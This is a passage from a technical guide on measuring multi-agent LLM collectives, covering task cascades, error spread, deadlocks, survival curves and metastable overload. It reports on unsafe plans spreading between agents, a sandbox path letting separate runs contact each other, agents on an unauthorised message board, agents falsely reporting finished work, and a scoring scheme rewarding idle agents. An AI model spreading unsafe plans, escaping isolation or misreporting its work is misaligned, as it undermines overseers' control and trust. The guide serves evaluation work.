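The total becomes very sensitive to $m$ as $m$ approaches 1. Raising $m$ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total from 1.25 to 1.43 tasks, while raising $m$ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5 to 10. The load grows more slowly with $m$ when the created tasks are smaller. If each created task needs only 10 calls instead of 40, the load grows by a factor of $1 + \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{m}{1-m}$, which reaches 1.5 at $m = 2/3$.

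To estimate $m$, the evaluator divides the number of tasks that grew out of earlier tasks by the number of all tasks. The denominator includes those tasks because they can lead to more. If 60 reports from users lead to 30 more from agents, $m$ is 30/90, or 1/3. Dividing by the original 60 gives 0.5, which would wrongly predict a total of 120 instead of 90. On the production platform mentioned at the start, agents started 35.8% of tasks. If every one of those grew out of an earlier task, $m$ would be 0.358, which corresponds to 1.56 total tasks per original task. Some agent-started tasks may have run on a schedule instead, so the true $m$ could be lower.

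The average also doesn't show how unevenly the tasks arrive. Suppose one task in 150 creates 50 others and the rest create none. Then $m$ is still 1/3, but the extra work comes in bursts of 2,000 calls. At 20 spare calls per minute, the server needs 100 minutes to clear one burst, and on average the next burst is due by then.

Real delegation seems to be uneven. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded teams of 8 to 512 agents and used logged identifiers to reconstruct which step had led to which. Of 342,300 delegation cascades, 27% had at least 5 events, and the largest had 118. The sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.28, cut off at the top by limits such as context length and token budgets. The largest cascades were larger in bigger teams. An evaluator should therefore report the 99th percentile and the maximum along with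 the mean.

Finally, the factors for attempts, calls and tasks multiply:

$$\frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{original task}} = \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{original task}} \times \frac{\text{calls}}{\text{task}} \times \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{call}}.$$

Suppose that in an hour, 60 user reports become 72 tasks, each task takes 44 calls instead of 40, and each call takes 1.25 attempts on average instead of one. None of these factors (1.2, 1.1 and 1.25) would saturate the server alone. Together they multiply the load by 1.65, from 40 attempts per minute to 66, which exceeds the server's capacity of 60.

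### What hard caps change

A cap on depth limits how many generations of tasks can follow the original. With a cap of $d$ generations, the expected total is $1 + m + \dots + m^d$, which is finite for any $m$. The cap makes little difference when $m$ is small. At $m = 0.5$, a cap of three generations lowers the expected total from 2 to 1.875. At $m = 2$, the expected total would grow without limit, and the same cap holds it to 15.

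But a finite amount of work can still be more than the server can handle. Starting fifteen tasks of 40 calls each every minute creates ten times as much work as the server can do. Even one generation would be too much at $m = 2$, because three tasks need 120 calls. A cap on depth also doesn't stop a planner from starting 50 helpers at once, which requires a separate limit on the number of helpers.

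A budget limits the load directly. If all the work that follows from one bug report may use at most 50 calls, including retries, then one report per minute can't push utilisation above 50/60, or 0.83. The whole tree of tasks has to share this budget. If each helper gets its own budget of 50 calls, a planner with 50 helpers can still use 2,500.

With a call budget, some legitimate repairs will run out of calls, because 40 is only an average and a difficult bug might need 100. Whether such a task counts as safely stopped or stalled depends on what the collective does when the budget runs out, so the evaluator should deliberately test that case.

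Caps also distort estimates of $m$. Suppose every task creates two more until a depth cap of three stops them. The tree has 15 tasks, of which 14 have a parent, so the usual estimate is 14/15, or 0.93, which wrongly suggests that the system is stable. Eight of the tasks sat at the cap and could not create anything. Leaving them out of the denominator gives 14/7 = 2, the true value. The collective should also log every delegation that a cap blocks, since a sudden increase shows that only the cap is stopping delegation from growing.

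### Errors against a single agent

Probably the best-known amplification figures for agents, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, also come from Kim and colleagues. These figures do not mean that the teams make 17.2 or 4.4 times as many mistakes as a single agent, though people often read them that way.

The paper has two error amplification factors. The task-level factor is the one that most readers would expect:

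$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks the single agent fails}}.$$

The trace-level factor is meant to measure how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The researchers estimated it from the tokens in recordings of each run, and the main text defines it in words, without a formula. The task-level factors in the table are ratios of error rates over all six benchmarks.

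| Arrangement | Success rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Kim and colleagues themselves put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these pooled figures. The difference may come from the method of averaging over benchmarks, because the factor varies a lot between them. By the same calculation, it was 0.57 for centralised teams on financial analysis and 1.92 for independent teams on Minecraft planning.

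The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1/0.534, or 1.87, times as often. It also cannot be a multiplier on total work, because independent teams took only 1.6 times as many turns, so it must refer to some part of the work.

Members of the independent teams never exchanged messages, so those teams' trace-level factor isn't evidence of errors spreading from agent to agent either. The paper reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for them. A wrong answer from one member could enter the combined output unchecked, but it could not mislead the other members. The paper also measures the rate of factual errors, on which independent teams did 4.6% worse than a single agent and the other three kinds of team did 22.7% better on average. A centralised team can thus have a trace-level factor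 of 4.4 and still make fewer factual errors than one agent.

The popular reading probably comes largely from Google Research's announcement of an earlier version. In that announcement, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and gave the 17.2 and 4.4 figures without the task-level ones. Such a rate can't be greater than 1, so these figures must measure something else.

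The trace-level factor also did little to predict success. After the researchers accounted for other properties of the teams, its main effect was indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.66$). This is weak evidence either way, because they used one value per arrangement for all benchmarks, and five values can't separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between the arrangements.

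The task-level factor is easier to interpret, but it depends on the model. When the researchers tried newer models on the web-browsing benchmark, independent teams had a factor of 1.18 with GPT-5.2 and 0.94 with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The factor also depends on the single agent's error rate. If a single agent gets 1% of repairs wrong and the collective gets 2% wrong, the factor is 2, although the collective makes only one more error per hundred repairs. If the error rates are 40% and 50%, the factor is 1.25, but the collective makes ten more errors per hundred. Evaluators should therefore publish both error rates as well as the factor.

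A factor near 1 can also hide offsetting effects, such as one agent introducing errors and another correcting them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to faulty input, then combined these responses to predict how errors would affect the whole system. Across six kinds of workflow, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Measuring agents separately can therefore help an evaluator find where a check would be most useful.

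### The reproduction number

None of the ratios so far measures whether an error keeps spreading. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number for this, and Wu and colleagues adapted it to agents. In their model, a session is susceptible while it has seen nothing unsafe. It becomes exposed when it receives an unsafe plan, and infected if it acts on the plan or passes it on. It recovers when it corrects itself or when someone resets or isolates it. The infection exists only in the text the agent is working from, so the model's weights don't change, and a recovered session can become infected again.

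If all agents are alike, the reproduction number is

$$R_0 = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma} \times q,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which an infected session passes material to others, $\gamma$ is the rate of recovery and $q$ is the probability that a recipient adopts the plan. Since $1/\gamma$ is the average time a session stays infected, $\lambda/\gamma$ is the number of contacts it makes in that time.

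The same calculation works for an ordinary mistake. Suppose the coder in the running example writes in its notes that a filtered export should be empty. Two agents read the notes per hour, and someone corrects them after 1.5 hours, so there are three contacts. If 40% of readers adopt the mistake, $R_0$ is 1.2 and the mistake tends to spread. If a reviewer corrects such notes within an hour, $R_0$ falls to 0.8 without any change to the model. Each original mistake then affects 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first, using the same sum as for tasks that create tasks.

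An $R_0$ above 1 makes a large cascade possible but not certain, because the first agent may affect no others. Growth must also slow once most agents are affected.

Agents in a collective are rarely alike, so Wu and colleagues use a matrix with one entry for each pair of agent types. Suppose an affected planner affects 4 workers on average and no planners, while an affected worker affects 0.2 planners and no workers. Going from planner to workers and back multiplies the number of affected planners by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The reproduction number of the whole system is the growth per step, which is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. It is below 1, so cascades end. But a mistake that starts with a planner affects 25 agents on average, while one that starts with a worker affects 6, so it makes sense to check the planner's output most carefully.

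Making mistakes rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but not their average size. The bug-fixing collective makes 57,600 calls a day. If each call has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unsafe plan, there is a 44% chance of at least one such plan per day.

### Why one-step harm is not enough

The reproduction number $R_0$ depends on the whole deployment, including the agents, their connections and whatever corrects them, so a test of a single handover can't determine it. For example, if the 85% harm rate of deepseek-v4-flash after a handover were its adoption probability, $R_0$ would be 0.43 with an average of 0.5 contacts per infected session and 4.25 with five.

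Even the 85% is not quite the right quantity, because it counts only prohibited actions that the recipient carried out, while the model also treats an agent that merely passes the plan on as infected. The remaining 15% does not measure recovery either, since it can include agents that ran out of time. Wu and colleagues conclude that measuring contact and recovery rates requires experiments with a whole group of agents.

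Whether one agent run can contact another can depend on a single setting. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, in which each run is supposed to be separate. They sent three fresh markers from one run's container (an isolated software environment) to another's, using the default Docker configuration of the program mini-SWE-agent. Turning off the receiver's network blocked the transfer. In Harbor, a comparable program that gives each project its own network, a direct request from one run to another timed out. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the experiment shows that a path existed but not that agents would find it.

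### Estimating spread from logs

To estimate the reproduction number, the evaluator has to know which agent each affected agent got its error from. Every call and message therefore needs its own identifier, along with those of whatever led to it (its parent) and the original task. Venkatesh and Cui used such parent and root identifiers to reconstruct their cascades. For shared files, the evaluator also has to log who wrote each version and who read it. Otherwise a mistake that travels through a file will look like two unrelated mistakes. To estimate recovery, the evaluator has to log when each agent stopped acting on the error or passing it on.

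Suppose the log shows 20 affected agents, of which 8 made the mistake on their own and 12 got it from another agent. The reproduction number is 12/20, or 0.6. As with $m$, a common error is to divide by only the 8 original agents, which gives 1.5 and wrongly suggests an outbreak.

This estimate works only if the cascades ended by themselves. If one mistake reaches all 50 agents in a collective, 49 of them got it from another agent, so the estimate is 49/50, which is still below 1. In that case, the evaluator should look at the early generations, before the mistake began to run out of new agents. If the first agent affected three others and each of those affected three more, the early value is 3.

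Some agents will have read the same mistake from several sources, so the evaluator needs a fixed rule for assigning each of these agents to its sources, such as giving each source an equal share. These cases matter because *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a model in which mentions from different agents reinforce each other and make an agent more likely to adopt the mistake.

### When shared causes look like spread

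Agents can also make the same mistake because they share a model, an instruction or a badly worded bug report. Suppose the company puts a wrong rule into all its agents' instructions at noon. By one o'clock, ten agents have followed it, most of them after reading a message from an agent that had already done so. The log would look as if the mistake had spread from agent to agent, because a parent identifier shows that an agent received a message but not that the message changed what it did.

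Wu and colleagues raise this problem about reports that OpenAI agents gathered on an unauthorised message board. The agents might have told each other about the board through some hidden path, had the same inputs, or found it independently. Their presence there can't show which of these happened.

Ordinary failures also often seem to have separate causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to where the errors entered. The visible symptom appeared a median of 5 recorded steps after the original error, and in 26 of the runs a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. An evaluator who assumed a single origin for each failure would be partly wrong about more than a quarter of these runs.

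The best remedy is an experiment in which the evaluator runs the same tasks twice, once with the faulty message and once with a corrected version. If 30% of recipients make the mistake after the faulty message and 24% after the corrected one, the faulty message raises the error rate by only 6 percentage points. If each affected agent contacts three others, the reproduction number is then about 0.18, instead of the 0.9 that results from attributing every mistake to the message.

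Another option is to plant an error so unusual that no agent would invent it, such as a made-up file name. *From Spark to Fire* similarly puts a tracer error in the first agent's instructions and measures the fraction of agents that have adopted it after each round of messages. In chains of agents, this fraction rises step by step as the error moves along. A planted error gives good data on adoption and onward spread, but none on how often errors arise naturally. An odd file name may also be easier to spot, or easier to copy without thinking, than a plausible wrong assumption.

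Automatic scoring can make errors appear to spread when they did not. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip after researchers had planted errors. The automatic judge marked agents as wrong for reporting a teammate's mistake. In the running example, such a judge would count a tester as infected for writing "the coder wrongly expects an empty file", even though the tester had caught the error. The evaluator should count an agent as affected only if it acts on the false claim or repeats it as true, and should check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

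## Measuring stalled tasks and agents that wait on each other

A collective can lose output even at a normal load if its agents spend their time waiting for each other or redoing each other's work. An evaluator can detect this by giving the same work to teams of different sizes and comparing how quickly they finish.

### How throughput changes as agents are added

Some work can't be shared. If a fraction $a$ of a job has to happen one step at a time and $N$ agents divide the rest evenly, the job takes $a + (1-a)/N$ of the time that one agent would need. The speed-up is the inverse of this:

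$$S(N) = \frac{1}{a + (1-a)/N} = \frac{N}{1 + a(N-1)}.$$

Amdahl's law limits how much adding agents can speed up a task. If 5% of the work can't be shared, 20 agents are about 10 times as fast as one, and no team can be more than 20 times as fast.

Under Amdahl's law, an extra agent never slows the team down. In practice it can, so the performance analyst Neil Gunther added a second cost to the formula in 1993, as *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) explains. The result is the Universal Scalability Law:

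$$S(N) = \frac{N}{1 + a(N-1) + bN(N-1)}.$$

Here $a$ stands for contention, the time agents lose queueing for a shared resource, such as a lock. The new parameter $b$ stands for the time agents spend keeping their information about the work consistent. Its term grows with the number of pairs of agents, because each agent may have to find out what every other agent has changed.

| Agents | Speed-up with $a = 0.05$, $b = 0$ | Speed-up with $a = 0.05$, $b = 0.01$ |
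|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 3.5 |

With $b = 0.01$, a team of 20 is slightly slower than a team of 5. Throughput peaks at a team size of $\sqrt{(1-a)/b}$, or about 10 agents here. Adding more agents beyond that point reduces throughput, which *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) calls "retrograde".

To estimate $a$ and $b$, the evaluator measures steady throughput at several team sizes, as in *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011). Throughput should include only correct results. The evaluator then divides each measurement by a single agent's throughput and fits the curve. The model server should have spare capacity during these runs. Otherwise, the fit mixes slowdown from coordination with slowdown from queueing for the model.

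Measuring the speed-up at only one team size can't show whether contention or consistency costs are limiting it. Lin reports that twenty agents sharing a locked file at Cursor had the output of two or three. A speed-up of 2.5 would follow from contention alone with $a = 0.37$, or from consistency costs alone with $b = 0.018$. Cutting the team to seven agents would reduce the speed-up slightly, to 2.2, in the first case, but raise it to about 4 in the second. Lin's description favours contention, since the agents spent most of their time waiting for locks. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts for everyone, but it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

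The Universal Scalability Law has little support from agent experiments so far. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for simulated robots that get in each other's way. For teams of language models, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested only Amdahl's law and left the extended version to future work.

The researchers wrote their sets of twenty programming subtasks in three versions, in which about 90%, 50% and 20% of the work could run in parallel. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from five agents to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times, respectively. When the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, teams gained the most speed on the most parallel version and almost none on the most serial one. On the most parallel version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed well below the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly below it.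 On the most serial version, teams on average used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median team was slower than one agent. According to the logs, this was partly because agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files that a teammate had finished, and started on functions before the code they depended on existed. They also had more idle rounds, in which they exchanged messages but completed nothing. Larger teams used more tokens without achieving a greater speed-up. An evaluator could easily count idle rounds in any collective that works in rounds.

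Adding agents can also affect accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues had one to eight agents discuss exam questions in turn. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The researchers had padded the conversations to equal length, so longer prompts don't explain the fall. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so four agents gave six more correct answers out of 51 than two did. The finding that token use grew with the square of the number of agents is probably more reliable, since each agent reads everything the others have written.

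### What locks and retries cost

Locks prevent agents from overwriting each other's work, but they can remove most of the benefit of having several agents. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten tasks from benchmarks of office work and cloud maintenance and wrote a conflicting task for each. Two agents running deepseek-v4-flash did each pair of tasks ten times under each of several methods. A run was correct only if the final state matched the result of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

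Without coordination, the two agents were about 1.5 times as fast as when they worked one after the other, but only 13% of runs were correct. Locks made the results far more reliable but caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, which left the pair only 1.04 times as fast as working in sequence.

The deadlocks arose because agents read many items before they change any. Several agents can hold a read lock on the same item, but an agent can change the item only when no other agent holds a lock on it. If two agents hold read locks on the same two items and each tries to change one, each has to wait for the other to release its lock. The software resolved this by cancelling one agent, undoing its changes and making it start again.

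The other classic method is to let agents work freely and make one of them restart if their work conflicts. In the same experiment, this led to 0.95 restarts per run. The pair ran at 0.93 times the speed of working in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Waiting alone can't explain a speed below 1, because even if one agent always waited while the other worked, the pair would be as fast as a single agent. The rest of the loss is work that agents did and then threw away. Cursor also tried a version of this method, in which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Lin calls it simpler and more robust than locks but doesn't report its speed.

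Lyu and colleagues propose a third method, in which the software notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides what to redo. The method was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In five of 100 runs, the agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

All these figures come from pairs of tasks that the researchers designed to conflict, so agents whose tasks overlap less should deadlock less often. But the experiment had only two agents, and agents in larger teams have more ways to block each other.

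### Kinds of stall and how to detect them

A fall in throughput shows that agents are interfering with each other, but not which tasks have stalled or why. A task can stall in four main ways, and each needs its own detection rule.

| Kind of stall | Example in the bug-fixing collective | Detection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The planner and the tester wait for each other | A closed loop in the graph of who waits for whom |
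| Activity without progress | The coder and the tester keep undoing each other's changes | No stated sign of progress within a set number of calls |
| Abandoned work | The coder's session ends early and nobody takes over | A time limit on every claimed piece of work |
| Work falsely reported as done | The coder reports a repair that it never saved | An independent check of the result |

To detect deadlocks, *SyncPlan* searches the waiting graph for closed loops at every step and has the coordinating agent make a new plan when it finds one. The graph is accurate only if the log includes locks and unanswered questions as well as formal handovers, and if an agent that asks "any news?" every minute is counted as waiting. A loop doesn't prove a deadlock if one of the agents has another way to proceed. For example, if the tester had asked both the planner and a human engineer, the engineer's answer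 would let it continue. An agent that waits for a session that has already ended is stuck without any loop, so the evaluator should check for that too.

To detect activity without progress, the evaluator has to define progress beforehand. Calls, messages and edited lines don't qualify, because agents can produce them indefinitely. The thousand agents that Martin describes had 60 statements to prove, and an automatic grader checked every proof they submitted, which gave a good measure of progress. For a bug report, the signs of progress could be that an agent has reproduced the bug, a test fails because of it, the test later passes, and the fix is in the main code.

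Evaluators can set the limit using data from successful tasks. Suppose that in successful repairs, 99% of the gaps between these signs are at most 25 calls long. A limit of 25 calls would then flag about 4% of successful repairs, since each has four gaps. Counting calls instead of minutes avoids false alarms when the server is slow, but it can't detect a deadlock because deadlocked agents make no calls.

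Repetition is a poor sign that an agent is stuck, since rereading a file or rerunning a test is often sensible. In the investigations that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) analyses, agents running Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

Retries can also lead to livelock, in which two agents keep invalidating each other's work, so both stay busy but neither finishes. Lyu and colleagues stopped a run and counted it as a failure if the same agent had to restart five times in a row.

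Agents end their turns before finishing the work often enough that Anthropic's guide to its current model, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, lists this among the first problems. In a collective, this does more damage if the agent had claimed the work, because the other agents will leave it alone. At Cursor, agents failed while holding locks, and some tried to acquire locks they already held. A claim should therefore expire unless the agent renews it, preferably by showing progress. If the agent's program renews the claim automatically, the renewal shows only that the program is running.

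The last kind of stall is the hardest to notice because the log looks normal. In one of the runs that Lyu and colleagues traced, it happened even though neither agent lied or made a mistake in reasoning. One agent had to find and repair every cloud service that was running a faulty software version, and the other had to make a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services, and the second then copied one before it was repaired. The copy was faulty too, but it wasn't on the first agent's list, so the first agent didn't repair it. Both agents reported success. The faulty copy would have caused no alarm until the next release sent real users to it.

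A check on each agent's work would have passed, so the evaluator has to examine the final state after all the agents have stopped. In the goodput outcome list, a task with a faulty result like this one counts as wrong. It counts as stalled only if the agents reported success but delivered nothing.

### Stalls in recorded failures

Researchers at UC Berkeley read recorded runs of multi-agent systems to build a taxonomy of their failures, called MAST. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* describes the resulting dataset of 1,242 runs from seven agent frameworks. OpenAI's o1 model labelled each run for 14 kinds of failure. Its agreement with human experts was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

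Several of MAST's 14 failure modes correspond to stalls. Step repetition, conversation resets and failing to recognise that a task is complete all produce activity without progress. Premature termination covers abandoned work and some work that agents falsely report as done. MAST has no category for deadlock, so an evaluator using it as a checklist would need to add one.

The categories also depend on how the system works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that belong to different parties and keep their information private. It concludes that step repetition and conversation resets don't arise there because both require a shared process. This seems too strong for step repetition. Many of the live runs in the AgentReplay experiments got stuck in loops, and an agent with a private history could presumably do the same.

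The frequencies in the dataset are also out of date, since many of its runs used GPT-4o. The dataset shows which failures can occur, but not how often they occur today.

### The dining philosophers

Deadlock is easier to study in a puzzle than in a software project because the experimenter knows exactly which agent is waiting for what. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's DPBench, five agents sit around a table and share forks with their neighbours. In each step, an agent can pick up its left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. As soon as it holds both forks, it eats and then puts them down automatically. If every agent picks up its left fork first, each holds one fork and none can eat.

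A run lasts up to 30 steps and counts as a deadlock if every fork is taken and no agent holds two, or if the agents haven't eaten a target number of meals by the end. The researchers compared five models with a player that chose legal moves at random, in 20 or 30 runs each. The agents chose their moves simultaneously in one condition and took turns in the other.

| Player | Deadlocks, acting at once | Deadlocks, taking turns | Meals per step, acting at once |
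|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

When all the agents acted at once, no model had a lower deadlock rate than random play, although there were too few runs to distinguish GPT-5.2's rate from that of random play. The agents were identical and had the same instructions, so they tended to make the same move at the same moment. Random play breaks this symmetry because the agents' moves can differ by chance.

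The deadlock rate doesn't reliably predict output. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 produced about the same number of meals per step, although their deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 70%. This may be partly because the test records a deadlock as soon as the agents are blocked, even though one could still put down its fork in the next step. In a working collective, the evaluator should check that a block persists before counting it as a deadlock.

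Claude's 60% deadlock rate when taking turns is a different problem. Its agents chose to wait in about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many runs reached the step limit without any agent holding two forks or releasing one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these runs as deadlocks but describe them as timeouts. Reporting deadlocks and timeouts separately would be clearer, because they need different remedies.

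The researchers then tried to fix the worst case, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash agents acted simultaneously. One round of messages before each move made no clear difference, and 87% of runs still deadlocked. Three rounds eliminated deadlock, while with five rounds 5% of runs deadlocked. Letting the agents remember earlier steps didn't noticeably help. Apparently the agents needed time to settle who would go first, and a single exchange only let them announce the same plan.

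Three rounds of messages took four to five times as many model calls. If the bug-fixing agents negotiated like this before every step, they would need at least 160 calls per minute from a server that can complete 60.

When the instructions required even-numbered agents to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, deadlocks fell to 0% and output rose to 0.73 meals per step, the highest of any condition with five agents. Under this rule, neighbours compete for the same first fork, so the agents can't all end up holding one. A software collective could use a similar rule, such as locking files in alphabetical order. Telling the agents to wait a turn or two at random also eliminated deadlocks, but produced only 0.28 meals per step.

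Increasing the table from five agents to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, and Llama's from 77% to 17%. This drop probably doesn't carry over to most collectives. At the table, agents wait only for their neighbours, so a closed loop of waiting agents has to include everyone, which is less likely at a larger table. In a collective where any agent can ask any other a question, two agents are enough for a deadlock. Five agents form 10 possible pairs and ten agents form 45, so larger teams may well deadlock more often.

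*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) later tested newer models under slightly different rules. Each agent had five turns, in an order that changed every round, and eating and putting down forks were separate actions. With five agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of 30 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Agents can therefore deadlock even when they take turns and use newer models.

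The study's main finding is that its scoring can give high scores to agents that finish no work. Each run earned 1 point for avoiding deadlock and up to half a point for meals, with small deductions for unequal meals and idle moves. Mistral-Small 24B scored 0.83 on average although its agents never ate, while GPT-5.4, whose agents did eat, scored 0.45. In a smaller experiment, a version of DeepSeek-R1 produced no commands that the software could read, so its agents did nothing, but it still scored 1 on average, the full reward for avoiding deadlock. An evaluator who rewards a collective for not getting stuck should therefore make the reward depend on finished work.

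Newer models have superseded the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in both studies and those that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested. Anthropic's current top model dates from November 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The deadlock rates therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts for current systems. But the underlying difficulty remains. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but have trouble working together as long-lived peers without a hierarchy.

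### Analysing tasks that never finish

Some tasks will still be open when a test ends. Suppose an evaluator gives two versions of the bug-fixing collective 100 reports each and watches every report for 60 minutes from its planned arrival. Each version produces a correct repair for 70 reports within the hour. The table shows how many reports still had no correct repair as time passed.

| Minutes since arrival | Unfinished, version A | Unfinished, version B |
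|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 70 | 88 |
| 20 | 42 | 76 |
| 30 | 32 | 64 |
| 40 | 30 | 52 |
| 50 | 30 | 41 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |

The 70 finished repairs took about 13 minutes on average in version A and 29 in version B. Like the mean latencies compared earlier, both figures leave out the unfinished tasks. Those 30 tasks had each run for 60 minutes, so the mean over all 100 is at least 27 minutes in version A and 39 in version B. If some tasks never finish, there is no true mean.

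A better method is to plot the share of tasks still unfinished against time. Statisticians call this a survival curve, and here a task "survives" until it finishes. The curve starts at 100% and drops whenever a task finishes. Its height at the deadline is the share of tasks that missed it. With a 20-minute deadline, that share is 42% in version A and 76% in version B. The median completion time is where the curve crosses 50%, at about 17 minutes in version A and 42 in version B. Unfinished tasks don't distort the median as long as at least half of the tasks finish.

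The shape of the curve helps to distinguish slow tasks from stalled ones. In version A, the curve is flat after 40 minutes because none of the remaining 30 tasks finished in the next 20. Most of them have probably stalled, so the evaluator should look for deadlocks and abandoned work. In version B, 22 of the 52 tasks open at 40 minutes finished by 60, and the curve was still falling when the test ended. This version needs more capacity or a longer test before anyone can say how many of its tasks stall. The 30-step limit in DPBench hides this difference, because a run that was one meal short counts the same as one in which no agent would ever have eaten.

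Often the evaluator can't watch every task for equally long, because some arrive shortly before the test ends. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Whenever tasks finish, it multiplies the curve by the share of the tasks still under observation that did not finish:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of tasks that finish at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number that were open and under observation just before.

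For example, suppose 60 of 100 tasks finish within 20 minutes. Of the other 40, 10 arrived so late that the test ends when they have been running for 20 minutes. The evaluator watches the remaining 30 for longer, and 6 of them finish at 30 minutes. The estimated share still unfinished at 30 minutes is then 0.40 × (1 − 6/30), or 32%. Counting the 10 late arrivals as unfinished would give 34%, which is too high, and dropping them from the data would give 27%, which is too low.

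The method assumes that tasks that leave observation early would have done about as well as the others. This is reasonable for late arrivals but not for tasks that an operator cancelled because they looked stuck. Tasks that the collective refused, shed or got wrong can't finish correctly later either. The evaluator should keep all of these tasks in the curve as unfinished until the end. If the collective refuses 20 of 100 tasks immediately and finishes 40 of the other 80, treating the refusals like late arrivals would suggest that it finishes half of all tasks, when it finishes only 40%.

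Survival curves are most useful when the evaluator draws one for each load. If a higher load only makes the collective slower, the curve stretches to the right but still falls towards the same level. If the load makes agents deadlock or give up, the curve levels off at a higher level, and waiting longer won't lower it. Broken tools and attackers can also raise that level, so the evaluator should first measure it without them.

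## Testing whether throughput recovers after a surge

Most overloads end soon after the extra work stops arriving, but sometimes the system stays slow or useless at a load it handled easily before the surge. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A test that only raises the load can't detect it, because the failure shows up after the load returns to normal. A surge test therefore raises the load briefly, returns it to its old level and measures whether useful output recovers.

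### How an overload can sustain itself

A system is vulnerable if it copes with its ordinary load but could not recover from some temporary overloads. The event that causes the overload, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, is called the trigger. The failure becomes metastable if the overload starts a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, that continues after the trigger has gone. For example, slow answers lead to retries, and the extra load keeps the answers slow.

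Many companies run vulnerable systems because the alternative is to leave most of their hardware idle. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 per second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (Charapko, 2024) argues that avoiding the vulnerable state altogether is often impossible or wasteful.

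Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The longest outage lasted over three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Load spikes helped trigger about 35% of the incidents, while engineers' errors and hidden bugs helped trigger about 45%. A surge test applies only a load spike, but it can still reveal a sustaining loop that a faulty update would also start. Brooker (2021), reviewing Bronson and colleagues' paper, quotes their view that the root cause is the sustaining loop rather than the trigger, because many triggers can lead to the same failure.

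Huang and colleagues also prove that no trigger can cause a lasting failure if

$$\text{ordinary load} < \frac{\text{normal capacity}}{w_L \times w_C},$$

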